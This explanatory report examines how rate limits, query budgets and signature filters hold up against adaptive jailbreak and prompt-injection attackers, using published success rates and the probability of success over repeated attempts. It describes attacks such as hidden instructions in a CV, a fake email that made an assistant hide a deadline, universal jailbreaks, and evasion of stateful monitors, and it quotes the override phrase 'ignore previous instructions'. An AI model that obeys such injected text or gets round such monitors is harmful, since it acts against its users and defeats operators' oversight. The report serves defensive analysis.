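# Rate limits, interaction budgets and signature filters against adaptive prompt attackers

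## What are these defences, and what kind of attacker are they meant to stop?

Companies use rate limits, interaction budgets and signature filters to protect services built on language models, the programs that answer written requests, or prompts, in chatbots such as ChatGPT. These defences are aimed at people who repeatedly try to make a model do something its operator has forbidden. A rate limit caps the number of requests a user may send per hour or per day. An interaction budget caps the total number of requests, and the operator may suspend an account that reaches it. A signature filter blocks requests that resemble attacks the operator has already recorded. All three make repeated attempts harder, but they don't make the model itself better at refusing.

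### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to give help it should refuse. Suppose a tutoring website instructs its model to give pupils hints but never full answers. A pupil writes that she is the teacher and needs the answer key, and the model prints the solutions. The attacker is the pupil, using her own account. The cases that worry governments have the same structure, but the user seeks help with weapons or computer intrusion. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's primary user.

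In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, to make the model act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model does so. The attacker here is a third party who may never use the recruiter's account, and the victim is often the user. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition of a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, which Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* summarises.

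Writers use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, where the user overrides the operator's instructions, and the programmer Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Two years later, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) pointed out the same confusion. The distinction matters for query limits because it determines whose account the queries come from. A jailbreaker sends all of them, so the operator can count them. In a prompt injection, the victim sends the query that sets off the attack, and a service that suspended that account would punish the wrong person. The operator has a better chance of catching the attacker earlier, if the attacker rehearses on the same service. David C expects that attackers will have to hone their attacks, and suggests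 that operators look for failed tool calls (requests from the model to other programs, such as a calendar) as an early sign.

A query is one request sent to a model or filter, whether or not the sender means it to succeed. An attempt is one try at the attacker's goal, and preparing it may take many queries. A flag is a filter's classification of a query as breaking the rules, and it may count against the account as well as blocking the query. The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that an attacker reaches within a stated number of attempts.

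The measured success rate can depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to mislead AI assistants. In one scenario, a fake marketing email got the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants held 271,588 chats, made 67,634 submissions for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions. The lower figure is the relevant one for a defender who limits attempts, because every chat would use up some of the allowance.

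### What each defence rations

A rate limit caps how much a customer can request in a given period. SecureDNA, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA against a database of hazardous sequences, has a simple rate limit meant to stop anyone from working out what the database contains by submitting repeated guesses. Two of its components separately log each customer's requests, add up the sequences requested in the previous 24 hours and compare the total with a limit stored in the customer's access token. However, according to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), the designers rely mainly on auditing, in which software and staff watch for unreasonable behaviour and can revoke a customer's credentials.

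An interaction budget caps the total number of tries, whereas a rate limit caps tries within a given period. A patient attacker can make 36,500 queries in a year under a rate limit of 100 a day, but only 100 under a budget of 100. The budget may count conversation turns, queries or flags from a filter. Suspending an account after ten flags is also a budget, but it doesn't limit a user who never sets off the filter. NIST includes caps on total queries and bans for malicious users among its suggested measures. Both depend on assigning the count to the right person, which is hard when one attacker can open many accounts.

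A signature filter blocks known attacks from being reused but doesn't limit how many times an attacker can try. It compares each input with stored records of these attacks, by exact text, pattern or similarity of meaning. David C is wary of the crudest version, which blocks phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

### Search, use and sharing

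An attack can go through three stages: search, where the attacker looks for a prompt that works; use, where the attacker profits from it; and sharing, where other people reuse it.

The stages differ greatly in how many queries they need. Most attempts during the search fail, so queries and flags accumulate there. Use may take a single query, if the attacker wants one answer, or many thousands. An attacker whose search produces a universal jailbreak, one prompt that works for a broad range of forbidden requests, can reuse it without searching again for each request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking.

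Sharing is also a real stage of an attack. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them from published papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers.

| Defence | Effect on search | Effect on use | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slows it | Slows bulk use; barely affects someone who needs a few answers | None |
| Interaction budget | Ends it when the allowance runs out, unless the attacker has other accounts | A cap on queries bounds it; a cap on flags does not, once the prompt gets past the filter | None: each newcomer starts with a fresh budget |
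| Signature filter | Takes away known starting points | Ends it once the operator has recorded the prompt | Blocks copies; weaker against rewording |

Someone who copies a working prompt from a forum doesn't need to search for one, so a limit on queries does little to stop them. The signature filter can block the copied prompt, but only after the operator has caught the original, and only if the copy resembles it closely enough. Timm and colleagues expected verbatim public prompts to work poorly because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts that used the same mechanisms.

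### Static and adaptive attackers

A static attack is a prompt written before the defence existed and never adjusted to it. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence behaves and changes the next attempt accordingly.

Researchers define adaptive attackers in slightly different ways. Timm and colleagues require the attacker to use feedback from the target, so a program that rewrites a prompt once without seeing the reply still counts as static, as does a scripted follow-up question. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put more weight on the attacker's knowledge of the defence's design. One of their experiments separates the effects of feedback and knowledge, using MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If some of the same actions appear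 in both runs, MELON attributes them to hidden instructions. An automated search with no information about this scheme succeeded 76% of the time by trying different attacks and keeping what worked. With full knowledge of the scheme, the success rate was 95%. Most of the success therefore came from learning from replies, which matters because a query limit restricts how many replies an attacker can get.

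Static tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task, failed against as few as 1% of static attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Filters did little better, although the researchers acknowledge that filters still stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

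How fast an adaptive attacker learns depends on what the service returns. The most informative ordinary reply is the model's full text, because a partial answer or the wording of a refusal can show what went wrong. Some services also return a score, such as the probability the model gave to each word or a filter's confidence that the input is harmful. With a score, the attacker can tell that a small change helped slightly even though the attempt failed. The least informative reply is only "blocked" or "not blocked", so an attacker whose attempts are all blocked can't tell which came closest.

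NIST suggests revealing less to users for this reason. This matters when interpreting the automated attacks on filters that Nasr and colleagues ran, because the attacker received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, which is more than a commercial service needs to reveal. But *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that beat the filters of two leading companies when the only feedback was whether each input was blocked. The institute added that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

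An attacker who plants a prompt injection may see even less, since the model's reply goes to the victim. Dziemian and colleagues concede that their competitors saw more than most real attackers would, because they could read the earlier conversation and see how the assistant responded.

### What an attack costs, and who pays

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and said they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. That is the normal standard in security research, and it is fair for a defence whose makers say it will withstand attack. It suits rate limits and budgets poorly, because assuming unlimited patience and accounts guarantees that the attacker beats them. They can only be judged by how much harder they make an attack for someone whose patience and accounts are limited.

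A defence that eventually fails can still make an attack much harder. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts jailbroke both for requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer. It links such progress to extra safety training, real-time monitoring and quicker repairs, so the comparison supports the general principle but provides little evidence about any one of the three defences here.

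Of the burdens on an attacker, the money spent per query is the simplest to measure. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues estimated that randomly combining known techniques would find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These estimates assume that the attacker already has the researchers' tools, so they leave out the skill needed to build them. An attack also takes time, which a rate limit increases directly. Accounts add to the expense if each needs its own phone number or payment card. The attacker also risks being identified by the operator, and this risk grows with identity checks and with every flag.

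Attackers can trade one resource for another, buying accounts to save time or using skill to save queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which is about people who copy a model by collecting its answers, makes the related point that an attacker's query budget depends on money, quotas and monitoring, and the attacker's ability to evade those controls.

These defences can also cost ordinary users money, sometimes more than they cost the attacker. *Identity Amortization* (2026) considers an attacker who wants 60 accounts on a service that requires a phone number for each. An honest user buys one verification code, while the attacker buys SIM cards and uses each for several accounts. By the paper's calculations, raising the price of a code by one cent costs the honest user a cent and the attacker nothing. Limiting each number to three accounts raises the attacker's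 total cost to $8.74 and leaves the honest user's at about 15 cents.

Query limits can misfire in a similar way. Snowflake helps people get round internet censorship by connecting them through volunteers' computers, and its designers would like to stop censors from listing those computers by repeatedly requesting connections. But *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) explains that honest users often need several requests before one works, and that many people may share one internet address. A strict limit per address would lock some of them out. Filters can also block harmless queries, and the share they block is called the false positive rate. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked so innocuous that a filter could catch them only by blocking many more harmless inputs.

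*TRACE* (2026) measures the attacker's effort per successful jailbreak by dividing the average effort per goal by the success rate. A defence's score is that figure divided by the same figure for the undefended model. For example, if an attacker spends an average of 10 queries per goal on an undefended model and succeeds half the time, each success takes 20 queries. If a defence raises the average to 40 queries and lowers the success rate to 20%, each success takes 200 queries, and the defence's score is 10.

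The ratio is useful, but it has two weaknesses. A tenfold rise in cost means little if the attack originally cost a dollar. An average over one attacker's goals also leaves out what other people can do with a prompt once it is public. The first of the two systems in the AISI comparison was broken in 10 minutes because someone else had already found and published an attack.

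## How does the chance of success grow with the number of attempts?

*TRACE* gives the average effort needed for a success, but an operator who caps attempts needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed before reaching the cap. A simple formula gives this probability if every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, some targets are much harder than others, which makes the overall chance of success grow more slowly than the formula predicts. Some attackers also learn from earlier attempts, which makes it grow faster.

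### The formula for independent attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. While k is much smaller than 1/p, this is close to k times p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance. The chance then grows more slowly. For small p, it reaches about 63% when k is 1/p and about 95% when k is 3/p.

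| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

The formula applies only if something changes between attempts. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending a blocked prompt won't work, so the attacker has to alter it. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time.

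*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeating harmful requests without a jailbreak. The researchers sent 50 such requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model. An automated grader counted no successes when the model answered each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when it answered each 100 times. One of the researchers also read the answers and put that share at about 42%.

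A cruder grader, which only checked whether the answer lacked the usual refusal phrases, gave a success rate of 100%, although some of those answers were incoherent. Any success rate over many attempts depends heavily on the grader, because repetition compounds a grader's mistakes as it does a model's. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, then after 100 tries it will report a success for 63% of requests that never succeeded.

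### Why averages rise more slowly

Published success rates are averages over many targets, such as different forbidden requests or different tasks in which an assistant might encounter an injection. Using an average in the formula overstates how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success.

If an attempt succeeds 20% of the time against half the targets and 0.1% of the time against the other half, the average success rate is about 10%. At that rate, the formula predicts that ten attempts per target will break 65% of them. The attacker actually breaks 89% of the easy targets and 1% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. After 100 attempts per target, the formula predicts nearly 100%, but the actual figure is 55%. The formula overestimates success because most of the easy targets fall early, leaving mainly hard ones for the later attempts.

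Any spread in difficulty has this effect. A common way to describe the spread is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). Its density at success rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), so when a is small, many targets have a success rate close to zero.

The share of targets still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution, which equals B(a, b + k)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function that normalizes the density. For large k, this share shrinks in proportion to k^(−a). This is a power law, so multiplying the attempts by a fixed factor divides the unbroken share by a fixed factor. If a is 1, halving the unbroken share takes twice as many attempts. If a is 0.5, it takes four times as many, and if a is 0.25, it takes sixteen times as many.

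Under the same model, an attacker who has failed k times against a target succeeds on the next attempt with probability a/(a + b + k). With a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, that probability is 5% on the first attempt, 2.5% after ten failures, and below 0.5% after 100. It falls because the failures show that the target is probably one of the hard ones, not because the target has become safer.

### Best-of-N and the disputed power law

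Researchers saw the power law in data before they explained it. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues published Best-of-N Jailbreaking, an automated attack that randomly changes a refused prompt and tries again. It worked through text, images and audio. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), the negative logarithm of the attack's average success rate shrank as a power law in the number of attempts. This quantity is almost equal to the failure rate once the attack has succeeded on most targets.

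This was puzzling, because the formula predicts that the failure rate for any one request will shrink exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the data, which covered 159 harmful requests and versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama. The failure rate did shrink exponentially for each request, and the power law appeared only in the average, because a few requests had extremely low success rates. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of success rates has the right shape near zero. The Beta distribution has that shape, as do several others.

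Llama 3 8B was the one exception to this pattern, with success rising faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the absence of very hard requests, since the attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the number of attempts allowed.

Someone testing a defence with 1,000 attempts per request will usually see no success on a request that works once in 50,000 attempts. Yet such requests determine how the chance of success grows at very large numbers of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the distribution of success rates across requests, including the share with no success yet, and use it to forecast the average chance of success. On simulated data, this cut the error in the estimated exponent roughly tenfold.

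In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the power law is clean, arguing that its exponent rises slowly as attempts increase. In his model, a refusal is a barrier that each attempt has some chance of crossing, and barrier heights across requests follow a bell curve. The success rates then follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer near-impossible requests than a Beta distribution. An attacker who can make very many attempts would therefore break more targets than a fixed power law predicts.

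In the fitted values, the chance that a single attempt succeeds can vary widely between requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, about 1.2% of attempts succeed on a typical request, but only 0.2% succeed on a request one standard deviation harder. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the equivalent figures are 4.6% and 2.7%, so the effect of repeated attempts differs much less between requests.

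Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 altered versions of each request and correctly forecast the results for 10,000. That is good evidence for the log-normal shape, but it comes from only five language models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the attacks added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a hosted service can't do. A check with altered characters, which a customer could type, showed the same structure. The dispute makes little difference for a service that allows 10 or 100 attempts, since both sides agree that success grows more slowly than the simple formula suggests. It matters more when someone uses a small test to predict what an attacker with thousands of accounts could do.

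### Success rates that developers have published

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in the system cards (safety documents) it releases with new models. Few other developers do this. VentureBeat found that, for the spring 2026 models, OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection and Google gave none.

Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, describes a chart from the model's launch announcement in November 2025. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If attempts were independent and all targets equally hard, the success rate would rise from 4.7% to 38% after ten attempts, which is close to the reported figure, and to 99% after 100, which is far above it. In the same chart, the success rate against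 Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 12.5% with one attempt, 60.7% with ten and 92.0% with 100.

The source of these numbers matters because the same model did much better on another test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* credits them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) supports this, since its Gray Swan test used one, ten and 100 attempts, while its coding test used one and 200. In the coding test, with extended thinking on, attackers succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% within 200. The card gives two Gray Swan results, one for injections hidden in outside material and one that adds jailbreaks and attacks typed by the user. The announcement's label, "prompt-injection style attacks", could fit either, so it would be wrong to quote the 63% as the success rate of hidden injections alone.

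For its test, Gray Swan chose attacks that experts had already refined in a public contest and that worked on several models. A hundred attempts therefore means a hundred ready-made attacks, none of them adapted to Opus 4.5's replies. Anthropic warned that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better.

These three figures can't show whether more than 100 attempts would raise the success rate further. A Beta distribution that matches the results at one and 100 attempts predicts 28% at ten, which is too low. A cruder model fits better. It assumes that 37% of the targets can't be broken and that each attempt on the other 63% has about a 7.5% chance of success, which gives about 4.7%, 34% and 63% at one, ten and 100 attempts. The Beta model predicts that an attacker would break more targets by continuing to 1,000 attempts, whereas the cruder model predicts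 almost no gain after 100. An operator choosing between a cap of 100 and a cap of 1,000 would need to know which model is right.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results from a newer Gray Swan test, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 prompt injection attacks aimed at irreversible harm such as leaked data or unauthorised payments. Against Opus 5, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. For 15 attempts, the formula predicts about 3% for Opus 5 and 38% for Sol. Rounding can explain only part of the gap for Opus 5, because even a true rate of 0.15% per attempt, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give a prediction of 2.2%.

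The comparison between the two companies isn't perfectly even, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some. If they did, Opus 5's advantage would be larger than it looks.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
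| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan (2026) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan (2026) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The last two rows show most clearly why the formula fails. They come from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built, which made 200 attempts in each scenario. In the coding test, about 45 of its 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In the computer-use test, where the model operates a screen as a person would, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. If those 15 successes had been spread at random across the scenarios, they would have fallen in about nine of them. In the other 13 computer-use scenarios,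 all 200 attempts failed, so a cap would have made no difference within those 200 attempts.

A safeguard can also improve one measure and not the other. Anthropic tested detectors that inspect outside material before the model acts on it. On the coding test, they lowered the share of successful attempts against Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The change may be noise, but whether the detectors appear to help or hurt here depends on which measure is reported.

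### What 6,000 failures can prove

Defenders did better in a public challenge in 2026. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an AI assistant that read email and held some secrets, then invited the public to make it leak them. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that about 6,000 attempts all failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with short instructions never to reveal credentials, change its own files or run code because of something in an email. The test cost $500 in model use. The only limit that took effect was on the receiving side, where the volume of incoming mail led Google to suspend an account.

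If 6,000 attempts all fail, p could still be as high as about 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts, at 95% confidence. The usual way to calculate this upper limit is to find the p at which n attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. The probability that all n fail is (1 − p)^n, and setting it to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. At the limit for 6,000 attempts, someone with 100 attempts would still succeed about 5% of the time.

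The limit applies to the average attempt that this crowd made. It is weak evidence about a skilled attacker, whose few attempts would hardly affect the average. Suppose that 20 of the 6,000 emails had come from an expert whose attempts each work 5% of the time. There would still be a 36% chance that all 20 failed. Willison also argues that the failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail.

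Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 support this caution. In computer-use tasks with extended thinking, a strengthened version of the Shade attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. In coding tasks, Shade failed every time, even with 200 attempts. The model was the same in each case, so the attack success rate depends greatly on the attacker and the task. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the computer-use test was simplified and used a strong attacker optimised against Claude.

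The same reasoning applies to a result in the Opus 5 card. Anthropic tried professional attackers' injections ten times in each of 129 browser scenarios, and none succeeded with the strongest safeguards on. Since successes tend to cluster in a few scenarios, counting 129 scenarios is safer than counting 1,290 attempts. The upper limit on the share of scenarios where similar attacks would succeed is then about 2.3%.

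### Attackers who learn, and attempts that depend on each other

So far p has stayed the same for each target from one attempt to the next, but an adaptive attacker tries to raise it. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 43%, compared with 10% without learning. The slow growth in the Gray Swan results is therefore partly due to the test's use of ready-made attacks, which don't improve when they fail.

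Success also depends on how an attacker arranges a fixed number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, another small open model, using 50 harmful requests. DeepInception, which wraps a request in a fictional story, succeeded 32% of the time with one answer per request. The other jailbreak, which rewrites the request repeatedly and bases each revision on the last reply, succeeded 64% of the time. However, it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, so it could collect 25 answers.

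The researchers then allowed both attacks at most five answers. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, while that of rewriting, now restricted to a single search, dropped to 16%. This turned rewriting's 32-point lead into a 50-point lead for DeepInception. The researchers didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, and the change affected the number of starting points as well as the number of answers.

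The formula helps explain the reversal. Five independent tries at 32% would give 85%, so DeepInception's 66% shows the usual slowdown from hard requests. Five independent searches at 16% would give 58%, close to the 64% that rewriting achieved at first. Rewriting's success seems to have come more from starting again than from continuing one line of revision. An attacker who works this way can start each search in a new conversation, so a cap on the length of each conversation would have little effect, but a cap on the total across conversations would hinder the attack.

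Neither attack is inherently stronger, so a defender who wants to know which to worry about has to test each at the number of attempts the service allows.

### When a cap is worth having

A cap on attempts helps most when it is far below 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If an attack works 0.03% of the time, limiting the attacker to ten attempts instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of at least one success from 26% to 0.3%. If it works 30% of the time, ten attempts still give the attacker a 97% chance. Against Opus 4.6 in the computer-use test, even a cap of one attempt would have left the attacker a 17.8% chance.

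On the newer Gray Swan test, allowing one attempt instead of 15 would reduce the risk for Opus 5 tenfold, from 2.0% to 0.2%. The same cap would reduce the risk for GPT-5.6 Sol from 20.0% to 3.1%, which is still higher than the risk for Opus 5 with all 15 attempts. A cap therefore reduces the risk by a larger factor when the model already resists attacks well, and even a strict cap doesn't make up for weak resistance.

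Because targets differ, later attempts add less to an attacker's chance of success than the formula predicts, so tightening a cap also reduces that chance by less. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts that cutting the allowance from 100 attempts to ten would reduce the chance from 99% to 38%. According to the published figures, it would fall from 63% to 34%.

When replies reveal enough for an attacker to learn from them, later attempts are more likely to succeed than early ones. A cap that cuts off those later attempts therefore prevents more successes than the first-attempt success rate would suggest. Automated searches that need hundreds or thousands of queries depend entirely on them. If replies reveal little and p starts low, most attackers will use up a small allowance before they learn much.

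All of this concerns an attacker who wants one particular target. An attacker who will accept any victim can abandon hard targets and move on, so total successes keep rising roughly in proportion to attempts, as they did in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can reach every assistant that reads it. If 10,000 assistants read the page and the injection succeeds against each 0.2% of the time, the attacker can expect about 20 successes, even though each assistant faces only one attempt.

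## What happened when image classifiers limited or watched queries?

Researchers studied query limits on image classifiers several years before chatbots became common. An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "dog" or "nudity", and websites use them to filter uploads. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past the filter has much the same problem as a jailbreaker, because the model runs on the company's computers and the attacker can only send it inputs and look at the answers.

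### Adversarial examples and three levels of feedback

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. If f(x) is the label the model gives to image x, the attacker wants an image x′ within a small distance ε of x that has a different label, f(x′) ≠ f(x). Many of the tests below set ε to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under one common measure of distance, this means no colour value may change by more than 5% of its range. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular one.

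The difficulty also depends on the feedback the attacker gets. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence. The attacker can then find the best direction in which to change every pixel at once, without querying the service.

An attacker who sees only the model's confidence scores has to estimate the gradient by changing the image and measuring how the scores change. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values, so testing them one by one would take that many queries for a single step. Score-based attacks save queries by changing many values at once.

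An attacker who sees only the label learns little except near the decision boundary, where the label changes. Each answer there shows only which side of the boundary the image is on, so the attacker needs many answers to work out which way to move, then takes a small step and starts again. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) point out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that this produces a long run of very similar queries.

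In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran two versions of the NES attack, one using the classifier's scores and one using only its labels. The attack needed many more queries without scores. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the median attack took 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with labels only. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the median was 10,213 with scores, and fewer than half of the label-only attacks finished within 100,000 queries.

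### How query budgets shrank

Ilyas and colleagues published NES in 2018, when a successful attack typically took thousands or tens of thousands of queries. Within three years, other researchers had developed attacks that needed fewer than 1,000. In *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues ran several of these attacks against the same undefended ImageNet classifier, allowing up to 100,000 queries per image.

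| Attack | Published | Feedback | Goal | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 2017 | Label | Any wrong label | 100% | 6,468 |
| NES | 2018 | Scores | Chosen label | 99% | 14,324 |
| HopSkipJump | 2020 | Label | Chosen label | 100% | 13,237 |
| Square | 2020 | Scores | Any wrong label | 100% | 346 |
| SurFree | 2021 | Label | Any wrong label | 100% | 645 |

Some of the drop in queries from NES to Square comes from Square's easier goal. Boundary and SurFree are a fairer comparison, since both use only labels and count any wrong label as success, and the average number of queries still fell tenfold in four years. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that RayS, another label-only attack, needed a median of only 328 queries on ImageNet.

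If an operator had limited each account to 1,000 queries in 2018, an average Boundary attack would have needed seven accounts. By 2021, an average SurFree attack would have needed only one account, without reaching the same limit. A limit set against today's best attack therefore becomes less effective as attacks become more efficient, and the operator may not notice because more efficient attacks also leave fewer traces.

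### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Attacks produce runs of similar images, so a service can look for those runs with a stateful monitor, a filter that checks each query together with earlier ones. Chen and colleagues built one that uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. The monitor averages the new query's distances to the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the service bans the account, either immediately or after a random delay that hides which query caused the ban.

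The researchers tested the monitor on CIFAR-10 and counted how many bans an attacker would incur before succeeding. The Boundary attack took 14,720 queries and 288 bans on average, and the label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and 6,377 bans. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, so the protection depended entirely on the price of new accounts.

In both cases the monitor issued one ban for every 51 queries. It can't act until an account has 50 earlier queries to compare, and it clears the record after each detection. In effect, it set an interaction budget of 51 queries that applied only to people who sent similar images.

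Chen and colleagues also tried to beat their own monitor by disguising each query, for example by changing its brightness. The best disguise reduced bans to 97, with a success rate of 76%. They then considered an attacker who could foresee each detection and wanted to keep a single account. If the service stored queries for 100 hours, waiting out 97 detections would take more than a year. If it stored the last 10,000 queries instead, pushing out the incriminating ones would cost about $1,500 in fees, compared with $20 for an attack on an undefended service. Storing the 100-hour record would cost the service at most 14 cents per user per month.

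The effect on honest users is harder to judge. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of ordinary images, and acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. If false flags occurred independently at the 0.1% rate, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures would have a 63% chance of losing their account.

Blacklight, Li, Shan and colleagues' defence, pools the queries from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. It rounds off the colour values in each image, uses a secret random value to convert short overlapping stretches of them into codes, and keeps 50 of the codes as a fingerprint. If a new query shares more than 25 codes with any stored fingerprint, Blacklight rejects the query but leaves the account open. It wipes its records periodically, for example once a day.

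Blacklight detected all five attacks on all four sets of images, mostly within seven queries. When it rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. An attacker could wait for each daily wipe of Blacklight's records before continuing, but the fastest attack would then have taken about three years. The per-account monitor flagged less than 2% of an attack's queries on CIFAR-10, and attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

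### The defences fail, and researchers rebuild them

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) defeated both monitors and two similar ones with adaptive attacks. The best attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against each defence on each dataset, although the weakest combination of attack, defence and dataset succeeded only 30% of the time.

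Attackers needed between 2 and 21 accounts to beat the per-account monitor, depending on the attack. The monitor still banned an account about every 51 queries, but the attacks now took fewer queries. SurFree needed 146 queries and three accounts. The Boundary attack needed 680 queries and 14 accounts, down from 14,720 and 288, partly because this version accepted any wrong label. The shorter attacks removed most of the monitor's value, as they would have for a fixed query cap.

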